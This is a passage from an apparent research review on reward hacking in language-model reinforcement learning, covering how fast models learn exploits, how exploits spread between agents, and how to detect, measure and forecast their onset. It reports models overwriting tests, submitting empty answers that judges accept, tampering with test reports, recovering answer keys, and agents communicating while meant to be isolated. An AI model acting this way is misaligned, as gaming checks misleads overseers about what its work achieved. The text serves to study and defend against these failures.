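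Many answers overwrote the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts earned little because the new tests still checked the solution, and the models' solutions failed them. Some of the attempts may not have been real exploits, since programmers often write tests below their code and the models could have learned to do the same. By about step 10, both models were mostly trying to solve the puzzles. From about step 25 they overwrote the tests again, this time with print statements that check nothing, and this soon became their main behaviour. Wu and Tang observed the same pattern with five seeds for each model.

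At first the model tried the exploit often, but few attempts were accepted, so the exploit's exposure was low. Someone who counted only attempts would have predicted that the exploit would take over much earlier than it did.

Models were slower to return to the exploit when they could solve the puzzles properly. On easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept finding proper solutions and never went back to overwriting the tests, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer puzzles and did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could influence each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful exploits appeared. This is consistent with GRPO giving a larger advantage to rarer rewards.

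| Experiment | Information about exploits before reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | None added | Successful exploits from about step 25 in both models |
| Wong and colleagues | None added | Exploits outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 steps |
| Khalifa and colleagues | None added | Two of eight models exploited the game |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 1.2% of examples | Exploitation rose in most of the six other models, often within 100 steps |
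| Hu and colleagues | Synthetic documents | All four models used exploits within 500 steps |

The experiments used different tasks, models and definitions, so the speeds in the table aren't comparable. The table does show that a model can find an easy exploit quickly without special preparation. Added knowledge seems to matter most when the model would otherwise be unlikely to try the exploit, as with the six models in Countdown-Code.

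### Does reinforcement learning make exploitation more common?

A model usually goes through many rounds of training, and each round can change how readily it uses exploits in the next. Thaman compared 13 models on tasks in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Every task could be solved without an exploit. Between 0% and 13.9% of attempts used one, depending on the model.

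Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining provide the most informative comparison. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. If these rates applied to a single exploit, it would first appear after an average of about 170 attempts in DeepSeek-V3 and about seven in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

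Thaman points out that this comparison is observational, because the models differ in all of their later training. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks even though their training included reinforcement learning, so such training does not always lead to a high rate of exploits.

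*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its eight test settings include programming problems with one wrong test, a salesperson's job with an unreachable quota, and a data-entry job with one empty file. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its original value. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

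The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the earlier models also struggled with the more complicated tasks, so they could not carry out exploits. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the training had rewarded exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

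Experiments with small models separate these possibilities better. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a version of the same puzzles that it could not exploit. When they later gave it the chance to replace the tests, it did so in about 0% of answers, compared with 79% for models trained with the flaw, so reinforcement learning alone did not teach this exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues found that rewarding exploits in one task can increase exploits in others. They tested their models on a separate set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 4% before any of the study's training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number game. Most of these exploits wrote the expected answers into the code, which the game had not taught. A model that has learned to exploit one sandbox may therefore need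 fewer trials to exploit another, even if the flaws are different.

### Exploits devised within one attempt

All the rates in Thaman's tests come from models that had finished training. The models received no reward or updates during the tests, so they found each exploit within a single attempt, not through training. For an exploit devised at test time, the number of commands or the time spent within the attempt measures the speed of discovery better than the number of trials does.

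Such exploits can be common. *BAITBENCH (2026)* gave seven leading AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. If a model with that rate started reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and its exploits earned reward, they would make up most of the trials even before the first update. A faster simulator therefore could not make them the majority any sooner.

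Attempts at an exploit can also fail at test time. Rogero describes Anthropic's analysis of a web-research test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs and succeeded in two. If this had happened during training, the two successes would have earned reward, and the updates could have made the method more common. An exploit that a model devises within one attempt can thus become the first occurrence in a training run.

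Evidence is mixed on whether models find more exploits when they do more work within an attempt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found higher exploit rates at high reasoning effort than at low. The difference was within the margin of error for three of the six models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation.

Harder tasks had a more consistent effect. Thaman lengthened the typical honest solution from 12 commands to 23 without changing the available exploits. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the smallest increases could be due to chance.

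The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to the risk in an eight-hour task. Each copy runs only three trials a day, which give the learning algorithm only three rewards, but the agent has hours in each trial to search for a flaw, and the task may be hard to complete honestly.

### When agents share what they find

The formula for the wait until a first occurrence assumes that trials are independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages even though they were meant to be isolated from one another, so their attempts were not independent.

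When agents share what they find, an exploit can become common without any training. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each attempt. Among 1,000 isolated agents making one attempt each, the chance that any of them finds it is about 0.1%, and if one does, the other 999 are unaffected. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery could spread to all of them during the same attempt. The share of agents using the exploit would then be a poor measure of how hard it was to discover. If 500 of the 1,000 agents used it, an engineer who assumed they acted independently would estimate its chance of occurring in each attempt at 50%.

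Hu and colleagues measured how often models copy exploits from one another. They gave models ten programs from an agent that had learned to tamper with test reports, then asked them to solve a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed exploit in 84.9% of its first answers, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first answer failed and it could revise its code after seeing the error report, it used an exploit in about 15% to 25% of cases.

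They also calculated when an exploit spreads through a chain of agents that learn from each other's code. Suppose a small share x of the programs in circulation contain the exploit, and each agent reads k of them. The chance of reading an exploit is about kx. If an agent that has read one copies it with probability θ, and agents otherwise solve the task honestly with probability u, then:

next share ≈ (k × θ / u) × x

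The exploit spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. If agents read five programs and have a 10% chance of copying, kθ/u is 0.63 when they solve 80% of tasks honestly and 2 when they solve only 25%. The exploit spreads more easily on hard tasks because agents see fewer honest solutions alongside it.

The experiments broadly support this. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits as agents passed code along. But on tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after the original agent had left. In one series with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exploits became more common and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

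## How to measure a discovery rate

The onset a team reports depends on what it counts as an exploit, how reliably it detects one, and how it handles runs in which no exploit took hold. The team should settle all three before training starts, because choosing a threshold after seeing the curve can move the reported onset by dozens of training steps.

### Defining the exploit and choosing a detector

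The definition has to specify whether to count failed attempts and trials that contain the exploit but still complete the task. Failed attempts matter because they can become common long before successes do, as in Wu and Tang's experiments. In one of their coding tasks, Deng and colleagues count an answer as an exploit if it includes its own unsound tests, even when the attempt fails or the code is correct. This count measures how readily the model tampers. To calculate exposure, an engineer would count only the answers that earned reward through the flaw.

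The detector is whatever decides if a trial contains the exploit. The policy must not be able to read it, and its verdicts must not affect the reward. If they do, training favours the exploits that the detector misses, and the measured rate can fall while the true rate stays high. There are several kinds to choose from:

- **Held-out tests** check the result on cases that the policy never sees. They can reveal exploits that nobody foresaw, but honest mistakes fail them too. In another task, Deng and colleagues therefore count an answer as an exploit only if it passes every example shown in the prompt and none of the hidden tests. An honest program that overlooks a few unusual cases passes some hidden tests, so it doesn't count. For a simulated robot, a similar check is to run the policy in a more accurate simulator and see whether its movement still works.
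- **A planted marker**, such as Prime Intellect's hidden words, allows an exact count, but only of the exploit that the researchers planted.
- **A rule** searches for known patterns. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules for 14 types of empty answer, such as a lone brace, and combined them with a separate program that checks whether the answer is correct.
- **A model-based monitor** is a language model that reads each trial. It may recognise exploits that nobody has listed. If a similar model also gives the reward, the monitor may accept the same bad answers.
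- **Human review** is slow, and people can be fooled, as they were by the simulated hand that hovered in front of the object.

A team needs to test whichever detector it chooses. Lyu and colleagues' rules matched all 6,123 labelled examples of exploits and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. Reference solutions are tidier than a policy's answers, so two people also labelled 150 answers from the experiment without seeing how the rules had classified them. Their labels matched the rules' classifications every time. The program that checks correctness gave the same result as a hand check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct but lacked the required formatting.

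### Why most early flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when an exploit is rare. Suppose the exploit occurs in 0.1% of trials, and the detector catches 90% of exploits (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other trials (its false-alarm rate). Among 100,000 trials, 100 contain the exploit, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the remaining 99,900. Only 90 of the roughly 590 flags, or 15%, are correct.

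| True share of trials with the exploit | Share of trials flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 45% | 99% |

This detector could show quite accurately when an unintended behaviour took over, but not when it first occurred. With 256 trials per training step, it raises an average of 1.3 false alarms per step, so the first flag would probably come in the first step, whatever the policy was doing.

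A published precision, the share of flags that are real, means little without the share of exploits in the test data. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a precision of 78.4% and a sensitivity of 81.7% for a combination of six automatic detectors. Exploits were present in 21.3% of the test trials. Together, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If only 0.1% of trials contained an exploit, the same detectors' precision would be 1.3%.

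An engineer who knows the two error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% from the flagged share of 0.59%. But if the engineer estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.58% instead of 0.5%, the result would be about 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. While an exploit is rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the corrected rate. One way to measure the false-alarm rate is to run the detector on many trials from a policy trained without the flaw, like the one that Wong and colleagues trained on puzzles it could not exploit.

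A person could also review all 590 flags and keep the 90 real ones. Finding the ten exploits that the detector missed is much harder, because they are spread among 99,410 unflagged trials. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of these to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Inserting known exploits and counting how many the detector catches takes less work, but the exploits that a policy finds may look different from the inserted ones.

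### Choosing an onset threshold

Once the detector works, the team needs a rule for deciding from its counts when the discovery happened. The table applies three such rules to an invented run, with the exploit's share of trials measured every ten training steps. The first rule is a share above 2%, which would suit an early warning. The second is a rise of at least five percentage points since the start at two consecutive evaluations, as Lyu and colleagues require. The third is half of all trials, the threshold that Deng and colleagues use.

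| Training step | Share of trials with the exploit | Onset according to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 10 | 0.5% | |
| 20 | 1% | |
| 30 | 3% | The 2% rule |
| 40 | 7% | |
| 50 | 4% | |
| 60 | 9% | The five-point rule, confirmed at step 70 |
| 70 | 18% | |
| 80 | 34% | |
| 90 | 56% | The 50% rule |
| 100 | 81% | |

The same run has its onset at step 30, 60 or 90, depending on the rule used. If one paper used the 2% rule and another the 50% rule, a reader comparing their figures would wrongly conclude that the exploit developed three times as fast in the first experiment.

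Low thresholds give earlier warning but are easily crossed by chance. Suppose an exploit's true share stays at 1% throughout a 300-step run, and an evaluator checks 200 answers every ten steps. The measured share would rise above 2% at least once in about 80% of such runs, but at two consecutive evaluations in only about 7%, which is a good reason to require two. Measuring the increase from the starting level also helps, because a detector with a 6% false-alarm rate would put every run above 2% from the beginning.

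The choice of rule can also change the number of onsets counted. In a set of 24 runs, Lyu and colleagues counted 12 onsets when they required a rise of 2.5 points at a single evaluation, and nine under their usual rule. Raising the threshold to ten points still gave nine. In these runs, an exploit that had clearly started to spread usually kept spreading, so the exact threshold had little effect on the count above five points, though it could still have changed the onset dates.

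The simplest solution is to publish the whole curve, so that others can apply their own rules. Evaluations also need to be frequent. If an exploit spread as fast as Prime Intellect's hidden word, a team that measured only every 50 steps might see no difference between the 2% rule and the 50% rule.

### Reporting trials and hours

A report should give the number of trials and the time that passed before each onset. At 256 trials per step, the three onsets in the invented run came after 7,680, 15,360 and 23,040 trials. If each step took 54 seconds, the average in Wong and colleagues' runs, they would come after 27, 54 and 81 minutes. The trial count should include any trials that a method such as DAPO discards.

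The hours to onset can't always be calculated from the step number afterwards, because an exploit can change the speed of training. Lyu and colleagues' main runs lasted 5.5 to 7 hours if no exploit took over. When one did, the answers became shorter and the runs averaged 2.7 hours. Suppose onset came at step 60 of 300 in one of the shorter runs. Dividing the 2.7 hours evenly between the steps would put onset at 32 minutes. But if the model wrote full-length answers until then, at about 75 seconds per step, onset actually came at about 75 minutes. Recording the time at every step avoids this error.

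### Runs that end before onset

A single run is a poor measure of a setup because the time to onset depends heavily on chance. Deng and colleagues trained with ten seeds for each of eight training setups. When they randomly split each setup's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average. If a team has only five runs of each version of a simulator, an apparent 20% delay in an exploit could easily be due to the seeds rather than the change to the simulator.

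Repeated runs usually include some censored ones, which end before onset. For example, ten runs of the same setup might be planned for 300 steps each. Five reach onset, at steps 40, 60, 90, 120 and 200. Of the five censored runs, one crashes at step 100, one is stopped at step 150 to free the hardware, and three reach step 300.

The usual method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some leave a study early. It estimates the share of runs that would still have no onset after each step. At every onset, the current estimate is multiplied by the share of the remaining runs that got through that step:

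new estimate = old estimate × (1 − onsets at this step / runs still under observation)

| Step | Event | Runs under observation just before | Estimated share without onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Onset | 10 | 90% |
| 60 | Onset | 9 | 80% |
| 90 | Onset | 8 | 70% |
| 100 | Run crashes | 7 | 70% |
| 120 | Onset | 6 | 58% |
| 150 | Somebody stops the run | 5 | 58% |
| 200 | Onset | 4 | 44% |
| 300 | Three runs end | 3 | 44% |

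The crash at step 100 doesn't lower the curve, but it leaves only six runs under observation, so the onset at step 120 lowers the curve by a sixth. The median onset is step 200, where the curve first falls to 50% or below.

Two common shortcuts make discovery look faster than it was. Leaving out the censored runs gives a median of 90 steps, because the runs that took longest are missing. Treating each censored run as if onset had come at its last step gives a median of 135. This second shortcut counts the crashed run as having an onset at step 100. It also makes the result depend on the training budget, since extending the runs to 1,000 steps would move the average onset later even if the policy learned exactly as before.

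Deng and colleagues use the last step in this way. This has little effect on the median if all runs have the same length and fewer than half are censored, because the median then falls among the observed onsets. If most runs are censored, the median is the length of the run. In the setup with the lowest learning rate, one of eight, the two groups of five runs had the same median in every split. The paper doesn't explain this, but we would expect it if nearly all of the runs ended before half of the trials contained exploits. Without that setup, the average difference between groups rises from 24% to 27%.

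The hazard rate is the chance that onset comes in the next training step, given that it hasn't come yet. The ten runs completed 1,660 steps before onset or censoring, and five had an onset, so the average hazard was 5/1,660, or 0.3% per step. It was 0.34% in the first 100 steps and 0.43% in the next 100. No onset occurred in the last 100, when only three runs were left. A rising hazard might mean that the policy is learning a skill the exploit requires, while a falling hazard might mean that training is making the exploit rarer. Five onsets are too few to tell whether the hazard is rising or falling. Even the 44% at the end of the curve has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 73%.

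These methods assume that a run's chance of being censored is unrelated to how close it was to onset. A crash caused by a full disk meets this assumption, but it fails if the run crashed because a robot had begun to exploit unstable physics, or if an engineer stopped the run because the reward looked suspicious. One exploit can also prevent another from spreading. Lyu and colleagues treat the other exploits as censored once the first has reached onset. They also use a related method, the Cox model, to test how a property of an exploit changes its hazard.

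### What an audit without exploits can rule out

If an audit of n randomly chosen trials finds no exploit, it still gives an upper bound on how common an exploit can be. An exploit with probability p per trial has a 95% chance of occurring within about 3/p trials, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

If an audit of 10,000 trials finds no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 0.03% per trial. At that rate, the 4,096 simulated robots, which complete 35.4 million trials a day, would produce about 10,600 exploits daily. A single robot that makes 960 trials a day would produce one about every three and a half days. To lower the bound to one exploit a day for the simulated robots, the team would have to audit about 106 million trials, or three full days of simulation, and find no exploits.

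The bound applies only to exploits that the detector would recognise. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.033%. The trials also have to be independent, and answers to the same prompt often are not. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers before training and estimated that any type of exploit missing from the sample had a rate below 0.075%, or at most one every five training steps. But the answers came from only 250 problems. If an exploit works on one problem in 1,000, there was only a 22% chance that the sample included a problem where it works, no matter how many answers the model gave to each problem.

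### Estimating exploits that nobody has seen

The bound from zero observations applies to one known exploit. A team may also want to know how likely the next trial is to show a kind of behaviour the team has never seen. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means automatically running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. A fuzzing run that has found nothing for a week may still find an error in the next minute.

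Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist who catches animals in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Each input is an animal, and each kind of program behaviour is a species. Ecologists use an estimate named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher:

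chance that the next sample is a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of samples

A sample taken out of the collection would be new compared with the others only if its kind appears nowhere else. The share of samples for which this is true is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of samples.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 447 paths through the program's code that only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After another 12 hours it was one in 1.3 million. No input had crashed the program. A crash would also count as new behaviour, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. The time since the last new path was a much worse guide, because it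 could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

A team could estimate the chance that a policy's next trial will show a new kind of behaviour by sorting a sample of trials into kinds, then dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds each appear exactly once in 10,000 trials, the chance is about 0.06%, though the new behaviour may or may not be an exploit. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts. If it treats every small difference in a robot's movement as a separate kind, every trial is unique and the estimate is 100%.

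The formula can also give a probability above 1 when one trial contains several behaviours. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose first test run reaches 23 pieces of code. Each piece has appeared once in one run, so the formula gives a probability of 23. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. In tests on eight programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. The same correction would suit trials in which a language model tries several new tricks.

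### Why a changing policy breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every sample comes from the same source, but training changes the policy after each batch. Many fuzzers also change as they run, because they keep the inputs that reached new code and generate further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the ordinary estimates are substantially too low for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

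Methods designed for changing fuzzers are not yet accurate either. Lee and Böhme tested three of them, including their own. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low for all eight programs. The other two gave estimates that were typically about 30 and 70 times too high.

The discovery rate is probably even harder to measure for a policy in training than for a fuzzer. A fuzzer adapts to reach new code, whereas training moves a policy toward whatever earns reward, so an update can make an unseen exploit more or less likely.

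A practical method is to freeze the policy at intervals during training and take a new sample of trials each time. Each estimate applies only to that version of the policy, not to the rest of the run. A simulator running 4,096 copies at real-time speed can complete 10,000 ten-second trials in about half a minute, while one robot with 20-second resets needs three and a half days. Reviewing the trials takes the same time in both cases, 167 hours for one person at one minute per trial, so the detector, rather than the simulator, limits how often a team can repeat the audit.

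### Do exploits appear in the middle of training?

Shihab and colleagues are unusually specific about timing. They report that exploits emerge in mid-training, between episodes 200 and 800, with gradual emergence in 67% of cases, sudden onset in 24% and intermittent exploitation in 9%. If this timing held generally, a team would know when to look most closely for exploits.

The study's design doesn't support these claims. It covers 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid puzzles, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each configuration. If every algorithm was tested in every environment, that makes 750 runs. The study analysed 15,247 episodes, or about 20 per run, and a run of 20 episodes can't show anything that happens at episode 200. Some algorithms don't suit some environments, so there may have been fewer runs, but even with half as many, the average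 would be only 41 episodes per run.

Perhaps the runs were longer and the researchers analysed only some of the episodes, although the paper doesn't mention this. If each run lasted 1,000 episodes, they would have analysed about one in 49. They define a sudden onset as one that takes 10 to 20 episodes, so most sudden onsets would have begun and ended between two analysed episodes. The researchers could not have distinguished them from somewhat slower changes using this data.

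The labels are another weakness. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 as an exploit if at least three of their six detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledge is circular. Only one or two detectors flagged a further 18.3% of these episodes. Counting those would have raised the overall rate from about 24% to 42%, so many onset dates must depend on the number of detectors required. Occasional false alarms could also produce the intermittent pattern in a run that contained no exploits.

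The episode numbers would be hard to apply to other environments. One game of Breakout can contain far more experience than one walk through a small grid, so episode 200 falls at different stages of training in the two. The number of trials before an exploit also differs enormously between tasks, as with the hide-and-seek agents and Wong and colleagues' language model. To establish a typical time or pattern, researchers would need to record every trial in each run, use the same rule to identify onset in every curve, and report how many runs followed each pattern and how many ended without an onset.

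## How to forecast discovery before training

Before starting a training run, a team can estimate which exploit a policy will learn first and roughly when. The simplest method is to measure how often the starting policy produces each exploit (its propensity) and how often the judge accepts it (its acceptance rate). Multiplying these two rates by the number of trials per training step gives the exploit's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded occurrences per step.

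### Auditing the policy and the judge

Lyu and colleagues tested this method in their experiments with a small language model and mathematics problems. The audit covered the 14 types of empty answer that their rules detect, such as a lone brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each policy and judge, they:

1. submitted a fixed example of each type as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it
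2. sampled 16 answers from the starting policy to each of 250 problems and counted how many of the 4,000 answers belonged to each type
3. multiplied the two shares together, and then by 256, the number of trials in a training step.

The 4,000 answers are about 5% of those in a full training run, so the audit takes little compute by comparison. But it has to use the exact strings the policy produces, because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ from its average for that type by up to 67 percentage points.

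Before any preparation, the model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, or about one rewarded answer every 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploits. Each type of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This let them change how often the policy produced an exploit without changing how often the judge accepted it.

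### What happened in the 36 runs

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Three of the runs had no planted exploits. In 12 runs, at least one exploit reached onset under the five-point rule.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which the top-ranked exploit reached onset first |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
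| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had the highest product of acceptance rate and propensity (its exposure), though it was not the highest on either measure. Acceptance rate alone predicts almost as well which exploits reach onset at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploit that reached onset had a higher exposure than one that didn't in 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 94%.

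A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was trained from another's starting point to grade answers more accurately, and it reached 97.9% accuracy against the other's 93.3%. Yet it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate judge. On the hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

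Exposure also predicted timing. By onset, the first exploit in each run had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to spread, doubling its exposure should halve the wait, and the 12 first onsets fit this closely:

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because 1.03 is close to 1, the formula gives nearly the same result as dividing 280 by the exposure. Most exploits had been rewarded more than 280 times by onset because they became more frequent before then.

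Lyu and colleagues then recorded forecasts before ten further runs. Six of these runs contained only two types of planted exploit, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. In all six, the forecasts based on exposure were right about which exploit would appear first. Every onset fell within the forecast's 90% range but came earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step.

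In the other four runs, a rule blocked one exploit. Exposure correctly predicted which remaining exploit would reach onset first in three of these runs, while acceptance alone did so in none. When the rule blocked the exploit that had previously come first, another reached onset only 10 or 20 steps later than the blocked one had without the rule.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a team plans to train with 256 trials per step on hard problems, and its judge accepts 25% of all the starting policy's answers. An audit finds three exploits.

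| Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Forecast onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.07 | Step 89 |
| Lone brace | 0.5% | 95% | 1.22 | Step 230 |
| Fake system message | 4.5% | 30% | 3.46 | Step 78 |

Exposure ranks the fake system message first. But the judge accepts it only slightly more often than an average answer, so on average GRPO would barely strengthen it. Lyu and colleagues offer a second score that takes this into account:

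score = propensity × (acceptance rate − average acceptance) / √(average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance))

This gives 0.016 for the claim of correctness, 0.008 for the lone brace and 0.005 for the system message, so the claim is now the most likely to spread first. One run with a blocked exploit shows why the correction matters. The exploit with the highest exposure never spread in that run, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for ordinary answers. The second score would also have been wrong about that run, but it ranked the exploit that eventually spread second rather than third.

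The claim of correctness is forecast to begin at step 89, after about 22,800 trials. Based on the spread in the original data, the 90% range is steps 47 to 166, a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. At 75 seconds per step, onset would most likely come just under two hours into training, but it could come within the first hour.

### Where the exposure forecast fails

All the onsets in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even exploits with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed rare, although the formula would have predicted onset at step 28 for an exposure of 9.4. Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage of each accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems, where few other answers earned reward. The two sets of problems also came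 from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

The formula is also uncertain for rare exploits. It is based only on runs in which an exploit reached onset, and no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 did so in the main runs. At an exposure of 1, the formula predicts onset at step 281, just before the end of a run, but no exploit with an exposure that low was the first to reach onset in any run. Training may have made some of these exploits rarer before they could earn enough rewards.

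For the model's natural exposure of at most 0.03, the formula predicts onset after roughly 10,400 steps, or nine days at 75 seconds per step. This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that the judge accepts every exploit. It still suggests that 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence that a run of 10,000 steps will also be free of it.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that a larger share of exploits in the fine-tuning examples led to earlier exploitation in their number game, so the effect of propensity isn't unique to one task. But Khalifa's and Lyu's groups both raised propensity deliberately by planting exploits, and an exploit that a model learns from ordinary data may spread differently. Lyu and colleagues also used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and counted only types of exploit that they already knew.

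Exposure forecasts only the first exploit. In four of the runs with two planted types, the policy started with one common exploit and another that was rarer but more widely accepted. The common exploit reached onset first in all four. In three of them, the rarer exploit reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the common one by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

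The change happens because GRPO compares answers within a group. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only answers that the judge accepts more often can become more common. To forecast the policy's behaviour at the end of a run, a team should therefore look for exploits that the policy still produces occasionally and that have a higher acceptance rate than the one expected to dominate.

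### SimHack: a simulation of training

Exposure predicts an exploit's future mainly from its starting rate. Deng and colleagues instead forecast how that rate changes during training, using a program called SimHack that simulates the training process itself. Unlike the simulators discussed so far, SimHack doesn't imitate a robot's surroundings or a code sandbox, and no policy trains inside it.

For every training problem, SimHack stores three probabilities: that the model's answer is correct, that it is an exploit, and that it is neither. One problem might start at 20%, 1% and 79%. The program then repeats two operations for each training step:

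- **Sampling.** It takes the problems that the planned run would use at that step and draws random answers from their probabilities. Sixteen answers to the example problem might include three correct ones, one exploit and 12 others.
- **Updating.** It calculates the reward of each answer relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, and uses the results to change the probabilities for all the problems.

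In simplified form, the update for each problem is:

new probabilities ∝ a × old probabilities + b

The values of a and b depend on the answers drawn. A large a strengthens a behaviour that the problem already tends to produce, while b can introduce behaviour that earned reward on other problems. SimHack learns how to set these values from a few real reference runs, which can use a smaller model than the planned run. It can then simulate the planned run 100 times with different random draws to give a range of dates for takeover.

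Deng and colleagues collected 325 real training runs with 33 settings. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced over 19.3 million answers. In 305 of the runs, the model could replace the test function that graded its code. In the other 20, it could write the answers to visible examples into its code.

For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast eight setups for a model with 4 billion. The setups differed in the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. Each had ten real runs, which they repeatedly split in half, using one half as the true result and the other as a rival forecast.

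| Forecast | Average error in the median takeover step | Rank correlation across setups | Penalty for forecasting early takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 7.9% |
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 | 8.3% |

SimHack could beat real runs because the median of five runs varies a lot by chance. In each split, the medians of the two halves lie on opposite sides of the median of all ten runs. Even a forecast that matched the ten-run median exactly would miss a half's median by roughly 12%, which is half the difference between the two halves' medians. SimHack's average error is about as low as this test can measure.

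SimHack was less impressive at forecasting early takeovers, the forecast a cautious engineer would need most, and barely improved on five real runs. The last column scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have been taken over, with a penalty four times as heavy for a forecast that is too late as for one that is too early.

The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. SimHack therefore uses less compute than five real runs of a single setup, and it saves more with each additional setup. These figures leave out the compute for the starting probabilities, for which the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, 20 times as many as in a 200-step run with 256 trials per step. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and the same answers can be reused for every setup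 with the same policy, but exposure requires only 4,000 answers.

SimHack also needs reference runs that use the same pool of problems and a detector for the exploit. It can forecast when a known exploit will take over under new settings, but it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has recognised.

### Choosing the order of problems

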